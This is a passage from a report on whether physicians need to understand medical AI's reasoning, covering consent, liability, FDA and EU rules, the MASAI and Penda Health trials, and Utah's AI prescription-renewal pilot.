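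Blackman and Veerapen doubt that valid consent requires even a general account of how a system reasons, and they suspect a double standard for AI. Doctors regularly diagnose idiopathic illnesses, which have no known cause, and the literature does not treat those patients' consent to treatment as defective.

Amann and colleagues also make an argument about values, which the comparison with idiopathic illness doesn't answer. A system that recommends cancer treatment may favor whatever prolongs survival, while the patient cares more about avoiding suffering. The patient can object only if somebody knows which goals the system optimizes for and how it weighs them. The stated intended use should include the goals. But knowing how the system weighed survival against side effects for this patient requires knowing the reasons for its output, so an opaque recommendation does make consent worse here.

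Ibrahim and Hudson are more concerned with what happens after an injury. England's statutory Duty of Candour requires healthcare providers to tell patients about a serious safety incident, apologize and give the known facts. Ibrahim and Hudson add an ethical duty to explain how staff reached the decision. They distinguish ordinary uncertainty, which an investigation could in principle reduce, from opacity that a vendor has built into the product. In the sepsis case, the hospital can tell the woman that the software rated her as low risk and that her medication hid a warning sign, but not why the software gave so little weight to her confusion.

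The statutory duty covers only known facts, so a hospital that honestly says "we don't know" has met it. The ethical duty also requires reasons for the AI's output, but an investigator can use them a week later. A system could therefore meet the ethical duty by storing the reasons for each score, even if the doctor on duty never saw them.

### Answering for the decision

In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, both patients and physicians thought responsibility should stay with a physician. The physicians saw a problem with this, because they don't control how the systems are designed or work. Ibrahim and Hudson make the same complaint about professional guidance in Britain, which leaves clinicians responsible for decisions made with AI even when they have no realistic way to question it. Amann and colleagues worry that doctors in this position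 will practice defensively, following the AI to avoid blame.

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* that an accurate tool doesn't relieve the physician of this burden, because a clinician is responsible for how general knowledge applies to a specific person, and a prediction can be accurate without settling what is right for that person. They also say that a physician who refuses, without justification, to use a tool shown to reduce errors is failing professionally, which makes their position harder to dismiss as hostility to AI.

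*It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* presents the opposing view that opacity is just one more thing to consider before using a tool. A doctor who chooses an opaque system knows that it is opaque and can fairly be held responsible for that choice. Doctors also have hidden biases and can't always trace their own reasoning, yet patients and colleagues still hold them accountable. Ibrahim and Hudson respond that one can question a human about a decision afterwards. This is true, but Hatherley and colleagues note that experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments.

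How much a physician needs to understand about the AI's analysis depends on what they are responsible for. If they are responsible for deciding to use the tool on a suitable patient, they need to know only its intended use and tested performance. If they are responsible for the correctness of each output they accept, they need either the reasons for it or the ability to make the judgment independently. A radiologist can look at a lung nodule and form an opinion without any explanation from the software. A family doctor using software that reads scans can't, and may be no better at judging the reasons for its output. Blackman and Veerapen similarly argue that a clinician who has nothing else to go on when judging a treatment recommendation can't assess the explanation either, and has to rely on the evidence for the tool.

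That objection doesn't apply to a fairly large group of physicians, who can't reproduce the AI's analysis but know something about the patient that the model missed. Explanations are most valuable to them. The emergency doctor, for example, can't calculate the probability of sepsis from forty variables, but does know that beta-blockers slow the heart.

### Do the reasons have to be the real ones?

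The reasons displayed for a black-box system's output usually come from a second program that approximates the first, which Hatherley and colleagues call post-hoc explanations. They quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. Other critics call the understanding these explanations provide "fool's gold."

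Hatherley and colleagues reply that an approximation can still give physicians a working understanding of the system, including a sense of how its output would change with different inputs. In the sepsis case, the doctor needs only a display showing that a faster heartbeat would have raised the woman's score, even if it doesn't show how the score was calculated. But the display has to be accurate about that effect. Ibrahim and Hudson warn that SHAP and LIME, two common methods for estimating how much each input contributed, can be unstable or unfaithful to the model, and can give clinicians a false sense of security. They would still accept these methods for moderate-risk tools, such as those that monitor chronic disease.

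Language models add a further difficulty because they can write what looks like clinical reasoning. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), clinicians who take this text for the real reasons behind the tool's output may believe they understand the tool when they don't, and may lose sight of the evidence about the patient. Experiments covered later in this report test how often explanations help or mislead physicians in practice.

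Rudin's solution is to use models simple enough for people to read directly, which would provide both the reasons and the mechanism. She denies that such models have to be less accurate, but Amann and colleagues think they often are. Blackman and Veerapen argue mathematically that because explainable models are a subset of all possible models, the best explainable model can at most equal the best model overall. This is correct, but hospitals choose among the products on sale, and the best of those may well be a simple one. If a readable model performs as well as an opaque one, the case for requiring it is very strong, because patients give up nothing.

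### The American exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act incorporates part of this view into US law. It sets four conditions for exempting decision support software from device regulation, and the fourth is that a health professional must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation.

Software that fails the fourth condition is still legal, but it counts as a device, which the FDA can examine for safety and effectiveness. For software that meets the condition, Congress in effect let the physician's ability to check a recommendation replace the FDA's review of the product. This exemption doesn't cover image-reading software such as the chest tool, however well radiologists can follow its reasoning.

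In January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on the four conditions. The earlier version treated software that gave a single recommendation as directing the physician, so developers had to offer a list of options even when only one made medical sense. According to the law firm Covington, the FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program could recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

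Legally, this change is smaller than the significant departure that Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes, because the FDA has kept its reading of the statute and only promised restraint. It also hasn't defined "clinically appropriate." But the change makes the fourth condition more important. A physician has to choose from a list but can accept a single answer with a click, so the information behind that answer becomes the main protection against accepting it without thought.

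The FDA mainly changed its reasoning about urgent decisions. In 2022 it held that software for time-critical decisions failed the third condition, on supporting a professional. The new guidance places the problem under the fourth, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. A reissue on 29 January removed a leftover reference to the old approach. An alarm for sepsis or stroke still counts as a device, and Ibrahim and Hudson's triage system almost certainly would too.

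This is a sensible reading of what understanding requires, since an explanation can't protect anyone if there is no time to read it. But its boundary is vague. The National Law Review notes that "time-critical" could cover many healthcare settings. Cooley adds that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute.

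### Reviewing one recommendation or the whole tool

The FDA recommends that developers disclose four kinds of information to meet the fourth condition:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected values

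The advice applies even to proprietary software. The FDA also wants developers to put the most useful information first so they don't overload the reader.

Only the last item changes from patient to patient. The developer could print the rest in a manual, and a physician who studied it would know the tool's intended use, inputs and tested performance. The physician could then partly review an individual recommendation, for example by checking that the blood pressure reading the software used is correct. The manual would not show how the software got from that reading to the recommendation.

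In the FDA's examples, acceptable programs give physicians more than a manual. One lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease according to practice guidelines and shows how the patient's information matches the criteria for each treatment. A physician can fully review a recommendation by opening the guideline and repeating the match. Another program uses the daily step counts of patients with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up options. It compares the patient with similar people and flags days with missing data, so physicians can judge the comparison even though they can't redo the analysis.

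Two of the agency's examples fail. One is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. Its developer hasn't adequately disclosed the inputs or described the datasets well enough for a physician to tell whether the results generalize. The program also gives no information about the key variables that influenced its recommendations. The other program ranks treatments for depression from a database of clinical studies. It identifies its inputs clearly but doesn't supply the full study reports or show which studies best match the patient.

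Suppose the mammogram developer corrected all three faults, and the screen now listed dense breast tissue and a family history of cancer as the main reasons to consider an extra ultrasound. The physician could confirm that the patient had both and that both were medically relevant, but not that together they justified an ultrasound now instead of another mammogram in a year, because that conclusion came from patterns in 100,000 cases. The physician would have to trust the validation study for that step.

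The disclosures let a physician properly review a single recommendation when the software applies rules the physician could apply by hand. When the software has learned its own patterns, the physician can check its inputs and whether its stated reasons are plausible, but must rely on evidence about the tool in general to judge the inference itself. The FDA has not resolved how this affects the exemption. Its guidance mentions machine learning only as one of several methods a developer might summarize, and Covington notes that the guidance doesn't address how AI products could meet the four conditions.

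### The European rules

The European Union regulates medical AI as a device and also asks that physicians understand its analysis. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, most medical AI counts as high-risk under the AI Act because European device law already requires an outside body to assess it. Developers will have to comply with both sets of rules, even if physicians can check the system for themselves.

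Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must also include information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable."

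Article 14, as published on the European Commission's page, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to monitor its operation, detect anomalies and remain aware of automation bias, in addition to the abilities listed in the first section. All of these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate." A hospital could therefore insist on knowing a system's intended use and tested performance, but would have a weaker claim to the reasons for each output. Neither article gives physicians a right to understand how the system works internally.

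The duty concerning automation bias falls mainly on the developer. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes this focus on developers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias, and questions how anyone would enforce a requirement of awareness. Even if a developer puts a clear warning in the instructions, a hospital can give its radiologists too little time to act on it.

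None of these duties applies to AI in medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them by a year, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that they will now apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where product law already provides equivalent protection.

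The revision of European device law may bring a larger change. Taylor Wessing reports that the Commission's December 2025 proposal would make the device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. If legislators adopt it before August 2028, Articles 13 and 14 may never apply in full to the systems physicians use.

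## The case for judging AI by what happens to patients

Amann and colleagues concede that doctors use treatments nobody can explain. People who would judge medical AI by its results think this concession undermines most of the argument for requiring AI to be explainable. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, though why it works is still uncertain. In both cases, they had evidence that patients got better. On this view, a physician who has the same kind of evidence for an AI system doesn't need an explanation of its reasoning.

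### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument in 2019 by comparing medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they understand nearly all the causes involved. Doctors understand only some of the causes of disease, and many of their explanations turn out to be wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, even though there was usually a plausible theory of why they would work.

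Some wrong explanations did great harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep the cancer from coming back, until a series of trials proved them wrong. Many experts expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. When researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, those people got cancer and died more often than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. Doctors could have explained these treatments clearly and honestly to any of these patients, but the explanation wouldn't have helped them.

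London adds that requiring explanations can make a tool less accurate, which harms patients. Suppose 100 of the people a hospital scans have cancer, and an opaque tool finds 90 of them while a readable one finds 85. A hospital that insists on the readable tool misses five more cancers, so it has to show that patients gain something that outweighs this. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues expect this gap in accuracy to matter most for images and genetic data, and much less for predictions from a few items in a patient's record.

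Critics of black boxes often cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It ranked patients with asthma as lower-risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used this ranking to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London thinks this was the wrong lesson. The network correctly predicted who dies under the usual care, and the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. The remedy is to approve a system only for the tasks it has been tested on, as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and to compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure results that matter to patients.

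The remedy is good, but somebody still has to notice the problem. A trial of using the network to decide which patients to send home would report an average result, which could hide harm to patients with asthma if there were few of them. The researchers became suspicious because they could see how the network treated asthma and knew it made no medical sense. Looking inside a model, or at least at what drives its predictions, is a good way to find out what to test.

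### Trusting a reliable process

Doctors already rely on things they can't explain, but that doesn't prove they should. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) try to justify this reliance with a position they call computational reliabilism, which holds that a physician is justified in believing a system's output if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may trust the dose because the program is reliable, even though none of them could retrace the calculation.

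Reliability requires its own evidence. Durán and Jongsma accept four kinds, and a black box can do well on all of them. Developers can compare the system's answers with known solutions and experimental data, and check that a result doesn't come from some arbitrary feature of the model. Experts in the field can also assess the system, and its use produces a record of successes and failures.

Durán and Jongsma argue that an explanation can't replace this evidence. Suppose a second program produces a heatmap to show how the first one classified a mole. The physician now has to trust the heatmap, and the program that drew it may be just as opaque as the first. Somebody could test whether the heatmaps are accurate, but the physician would then still be relying on test results, now for the second program. Durán and Jongsma would still count transparency as one more sign of reliability.

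Their account doesn't say how reliable a tool must be for a given use, which is the guidance a hospital would most want. Reliability "most of the time" might be enough for sorting a reading list but would be alarming for chemotherapy. Reliability, in their account, also depends on where the tool is used. They point out that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. An American oncologist's justification for relying on it therefore did not extend to a Danish one.

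Durán and Jongsma also hold that a justified belief isn't enough to justify an act. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. To be safe, one physician might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for the first symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never get the infection. Both believe the prediction, and the data support either choice. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, the first being that a justified belief doesn't determine how a physician should act.

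Durán and Jongsma use the same distinction to answer the worry about a cancer system that favors survival when the patient cares more about avoiding suffering. They blame the lack of choice, not the system's opacity. A system could rank several suitable treatments, and the physician could discuss the risks and side effects of each with the patient. This works if the patient also learns what the ranking is based on, which the developer can state without explaining the system's inner workings.

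### When explanations make things worse

Babic and colleagues argue that physicians may be better off with no explanation than with one produced after the fact. Such an explanation only approximates the original program, so the physician gets what they call "ersatz understanding" and may become more confident without being better informed. A medically insignificant change of a few pixels in a scan may also produce a very different explanation.

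They also don't expect such explanations to help much after an accident. A modern product may chain multiple black boxes together, so an investigator would have to combine several partial approximations, any of which could be misleading about the real fault.

The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, who published a similar critique with two colleagues in 2021, would instead use explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on one of her talks. That use suits the pneumonia network, where specialists with time to investigate found the problem. Explanations are less promising for a radiologist with a heatmap, because heatmaps located disease on X-rays less well than radiologists did, as Harvard Catalyst reports. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025)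 revisits the critics' objections and defends explanations.

Even Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing. If a system decides which patients get one of a few dialysis machines, they want a model built so that people can understand how it works, even if it is less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure as well as a good result. They don't extend this exception to diagnosis. Their example is a network that detects abnormal heart rhythms, where a patient mainly needs the answer to be right.

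### How far the drug comparison goes

Many physicians know nothing about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. Babic and colleagues think this is reasonable, because physicians know that the FDA approved the drug and that other experts have examined it. They would like trust in medical AI to work the same way. But they also point out that most AI devices had by then reached the US market through a route in which developers must show substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A physician who trusts one of these devices like an approved drug is therefore usually assuming that it was tested in a clinical trial when it was not.

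Even an AI tool backed by a good trial is less stable than a drug. Aspirin contains the same substance today as it did fifty years ago, but a developer can alter software overnight. The software's accuracy can also drift without any change to the code, when a hospital replaces its scanners or its patients change. Patients outside a drug trial also differ from those in it, but a drug's effect doesn't depend on how a hospital formats its records.

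Software errors may also fall repeatedly on the same kind of patient. Suppose a tool gives a wrong answer for 10 of every 1,000 patients, or 1%. If the errors are random, every patient faces the same 1% risk. If all 10 occur among the 50 patients who have had chest surgery, those patients face a 20% risk and the other 950 face none, but the overall error rate is still 1%. Drugs can harm particular groups too, but a faulty software update can simultaneously reach every hospital that uses the tool.

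Proponents reply that researchers can repeat the validation of software far more easily than a drug trial. They can run a new version on thousands of stored scans without exposing any patient to it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives an example from mammography. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1% for the older one. For cancers that emerged only after a negative screen, the two versions were practically equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%. A hospital deciding whether to upgrade would want both results.

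But stored scans can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores, or what will then happen to patients. The drug comparison therefore supports asking for trials, but the result of one trial doesn't stay reliable for as long as it would for a drug. A hospital also needs repeated checks and a reason to think that each new version is similar enough to the one tested.

### A trial in breast screening

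Some of the best outcome evidence for medical AI comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. European screening programs normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, and the trial tested whether software could safely reduce that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four Swedish sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

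The researchers first checked that the new arrangement did not miss cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that in interim results for the first 80,033 women, 6.1 cancers per 1,000 were detected with AI and 5.1 without. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites a later analysis in which the figures were 6.4 and 5.0 and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

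Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily benefit patients, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, the trial's senior author, Kristina Lång, calls their rate "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality," but the trial has not shown that fewer women die.

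MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. This design makes sense when the new method would be worth having even if patients did no better, in this case because it reduces the work for scarce radiologists. The margin was a 20% increase in interval cancers. To pass, the whole confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, had to stay below that margin.

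*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the other group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Since 18% is below the margin, the AI arrangement passed. But the range includes no difference, so the trial did not prove a reduction.

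Much of the publicity omitted this distinction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reproduces a press release that presents the 12% fall as an established effect, whereas the expert panel correctly calls it nonsignificant. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These numbers are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

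Sensitivity improved significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, with specificity at 98.5% in both groups. The raw counts are a reason for some caution about the size of the gain. Doctors found 420 cancers in the AI group, at screening or afterwards, and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have produced groups with about the same amount of disease, so most of the 65 extra cancers were probably either found years early by AI, which is the purpose of screening, or would never have troubled the woman. Finding cancers that would never have caused trouble raises measured sensitivity without helping anybody. The expert panel thinks the early finds were mostly beneficial, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up should help to show whether the panel is right.

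The trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine. Its radiologists were fairly experienced, and the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), notes that the trial also does not settle long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness. Still, for a screening program deciding whether it can safely drop the second reading for most women, the trial is much more useful than any account of how the software computes its scores.

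### Fewer errors in Nairobi

Researchers can have good evidence about clinicians' decisions without having good evidence about what happens to patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines AI Consult, a safety check built on OpenAI's GPT-4o language model, at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Most of the clinics' staff are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. As they fill in the patient's record, the tool reviews each step and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert opens a window with a reason and a suggested action. The clinician has to acknowledge the alert but can leave the decision unchanged.

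Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to the tool in a study of nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the panel found a treatment error in more than half of the visits handled without AI.

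The raters saw only what the clinicians had written. Clinicians with AI wrote longer notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Neither problem accounts for the whole result, since the panel also found fewer wrong diagnoses and unsuitable prescriptions, but both make the exact size of the improvement uncertain.

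Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no outcome data. Patients' later behavior was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate medication (7.9% compared with 12.3%), probably because they were content to have been given something.

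The benefit also depended on Penda's efforts to get clinicians to act on the alerts. In the first month, clinicians who could see the tool's red alerts left about as many unresolved as it would have raised for colleagues for whom it ran silently. Penda changed the prompts and made the tool faster, then appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how their responses to alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell from over a third to 20%. Before this campaign, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance. Visits with AI also took longer, a median of 16 minutes instead of 13.

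An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died in the AI group during that first month. The tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physician raters and took part in the analysis, which is a reason to want an independent trial.

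### The same tool, tested on patient outcomes

Such a trial followed almost immediately. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues note in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) that researchers typically evaluate language models retrospectively. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues instead randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, as judged by a panel of experts. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, though some Penda staff were among the paper's authors.

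Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures lean in opposite directions. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group but less than 9% of the other. Neither set of figures establishes a benefit from AI.

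The trial confirmed that the tool improves what clinicians write. An expert panel was considerably more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had used AI. But the researchers found no clear improvement in diagnosis or prescribing for the conditions they examined closely, including hypertension, malaria and childhood malnutrition. Clinicians with AI identified slightly fewer patients as at risk of diabetes.

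One possible reason for the gap is that clinicians often didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of cases. Another possible reason is that most primary care patients recover anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even meaningful improvements in reasoning may change outcomes too little to measure. The university estimates that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on rare events such as hospitalization or death.

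Agweyu and colleagues looked for an improvement and didn't find one, which is different from MASAI's finding of non-inferiority. MASAI's researchers set a limit beforehand on how much worse the result could be, and then ruled out anything beyond it. Agweyu and colleagues' adjusted result does make a large increase in treatment failures unlikely, and they found no sign that the tool had caused serious harm. The language model cost about four cents per patient, so even a small benefit would be worth having, but the trial has not shown one.

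### What the results permit

MASAI gives a screening program good grounds to use the version of the software it tested, in the same workflow, for women like those in the trial. It doesn't support removing radiologists, since at least one read every mammogram. The Swedish radiologists used the older of the two versions compared above. A program that installs the newer one is relying on the trial plus a judgment that the change won't make things worse. The retest on past mammograms supports that judgment but doesn't prove it.

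The Kenyan results support a weaker conclusion, that clinics like Penda's can reasonably use AI Consult as a safe aid to better records and treatment plans if they also do the coaching. The clinics can't yet tell patients that it will help them recover. On present evidence, the tool would not meet a standard that requires patient benefit, even though it gives a reason with every alert. Hospitals with more highly trained staff have less reason to expect the same reduction in errors, because their clinicians probably make fewer to begin with.

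Neither set of results shows that a physician should follow the software in a particular case. The Swedish trial compared women whose radiologists had AI with women whose radiologists didn't. Radiologists could dismiss any of the software's flags, and the trial did not compare the flags they followed with those they dismissed. A radiologist therefore has good evidence for working with the software, but much weaker evidence for acting on a particular flag without seeing the reason for it.

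## The case for supervising AI without reviewing every case

In the Swedish and Kenyan trials, a clinician took part in every decision. Some people argue that for certain tasks it is enough to supervise the AI in aggregate, by checking samples of its work and tracking its error rates. This position goes further than an outcome-focused standard, since a hospital could accept a tool purely on its results and still have a physician sign off on everything it does.

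### Why stop checking every output?

The usual example is prescription renewal. A patient with high blood pressure may take the same pill for years, and each time the prescription runs out, a clinician has to authorize more. Renewals make up roughly 80% of medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. At two minutes each, 1,000 renewals take a physician about 33 hours. If software interviews the patients but a physician still reads every interview, much of that work remains.

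Supporters also point to patients who have no physician to ask. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state lack a primary care provider. It also cites estimates that not taking medication as prescribed leads to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending. Faster renewals could prevent only a fraction of these deaths and this spending. Matt Pavelle, who co-founded the company running Utah's pilot, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, a figure that includes patients who can't afford the drug.

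Routine sign-off may also catch few errors. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, argue that as a system becomes more accurate, its reviewer stops exercising judgment and starts waiting for rare errors, which people do badly. They cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to stay alert for rare events after 30 minutes.

Clinicians don't always review ordinary renewals carefully either. The Utah memorandum describes clinicians covering for colleagues who work through a queue of requests with little review of each patient's recent tests. Pharmacists in Utah can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorization. On this view, it is fairer to compare an AI renewal with a hurried approval than with a thorough consultation.

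An opinion piece in *JAMA* by former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel and others goes much further. Owens reports that they expect AI that outperforms doctors to be ready for some medical workflows by 2030, and that they think keeping humans in the loop may make care worse. If they are right, hospitals should drop case-by-case review even where they have plenty of physicians.

### Utah's prescription renewals

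Utah has gone furthest in testing AI supervision without review of every case. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules to let companies try AI under state monitoring. In January 2026, Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions there. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene.

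The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it hands the case to a physician. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the physician works for Doctronic's own telehealth service. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The software may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

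The original list has 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and, according to the state's memorandum, drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The monitoring exclusion is loose, since the list includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. The same memorandum lists kidney tests for metformin, and thyroid tests, as useful information that pharmacy records don't reliably contain.

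Physician review decreases in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyze escalated cases every quarter and examine the system's overall performance and clinical outcomes once a year.

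Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes a 10% sample in the second phase, which would be a much weaker check, but the agreement is the more reliable source. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that Doctronic must show consistent safety in each phase before starting the next.

In May, the state published results from the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, the software recommended about 720 renewals and passed 280 to a physician. The first physician to review the 720 agreed with about 655 (91%) and wanted more information on the other 65. A second physician reviewed those 65 and accepted roughly two-thirds, which brought the state's figure to 97%. Physicians thought 87 of the 280 escalated cases had not needed escalating.

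The 97% figure is generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the score. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information its software had gathered, so they would probably miss a problem that the patient hadn't mentioned and that wasn't in the pharmacy record. The state has started an independent review.

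In the third phase, no physician would see any of the 720 renewals before the patient got the drug, including the 65 that prompted a request for more information. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many escalations physicians considered overcautious. But the state's AI office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A retuned system would differ from the one that physicians had reviewed.

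About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the system's disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found ways someone might deliberately misuse the system, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, after the state relaxes physician review.

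In May the office also proposed tighter rules for risky drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician after about 90 days. The office considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to give access or have a free telehealth visit, and note why they decline.

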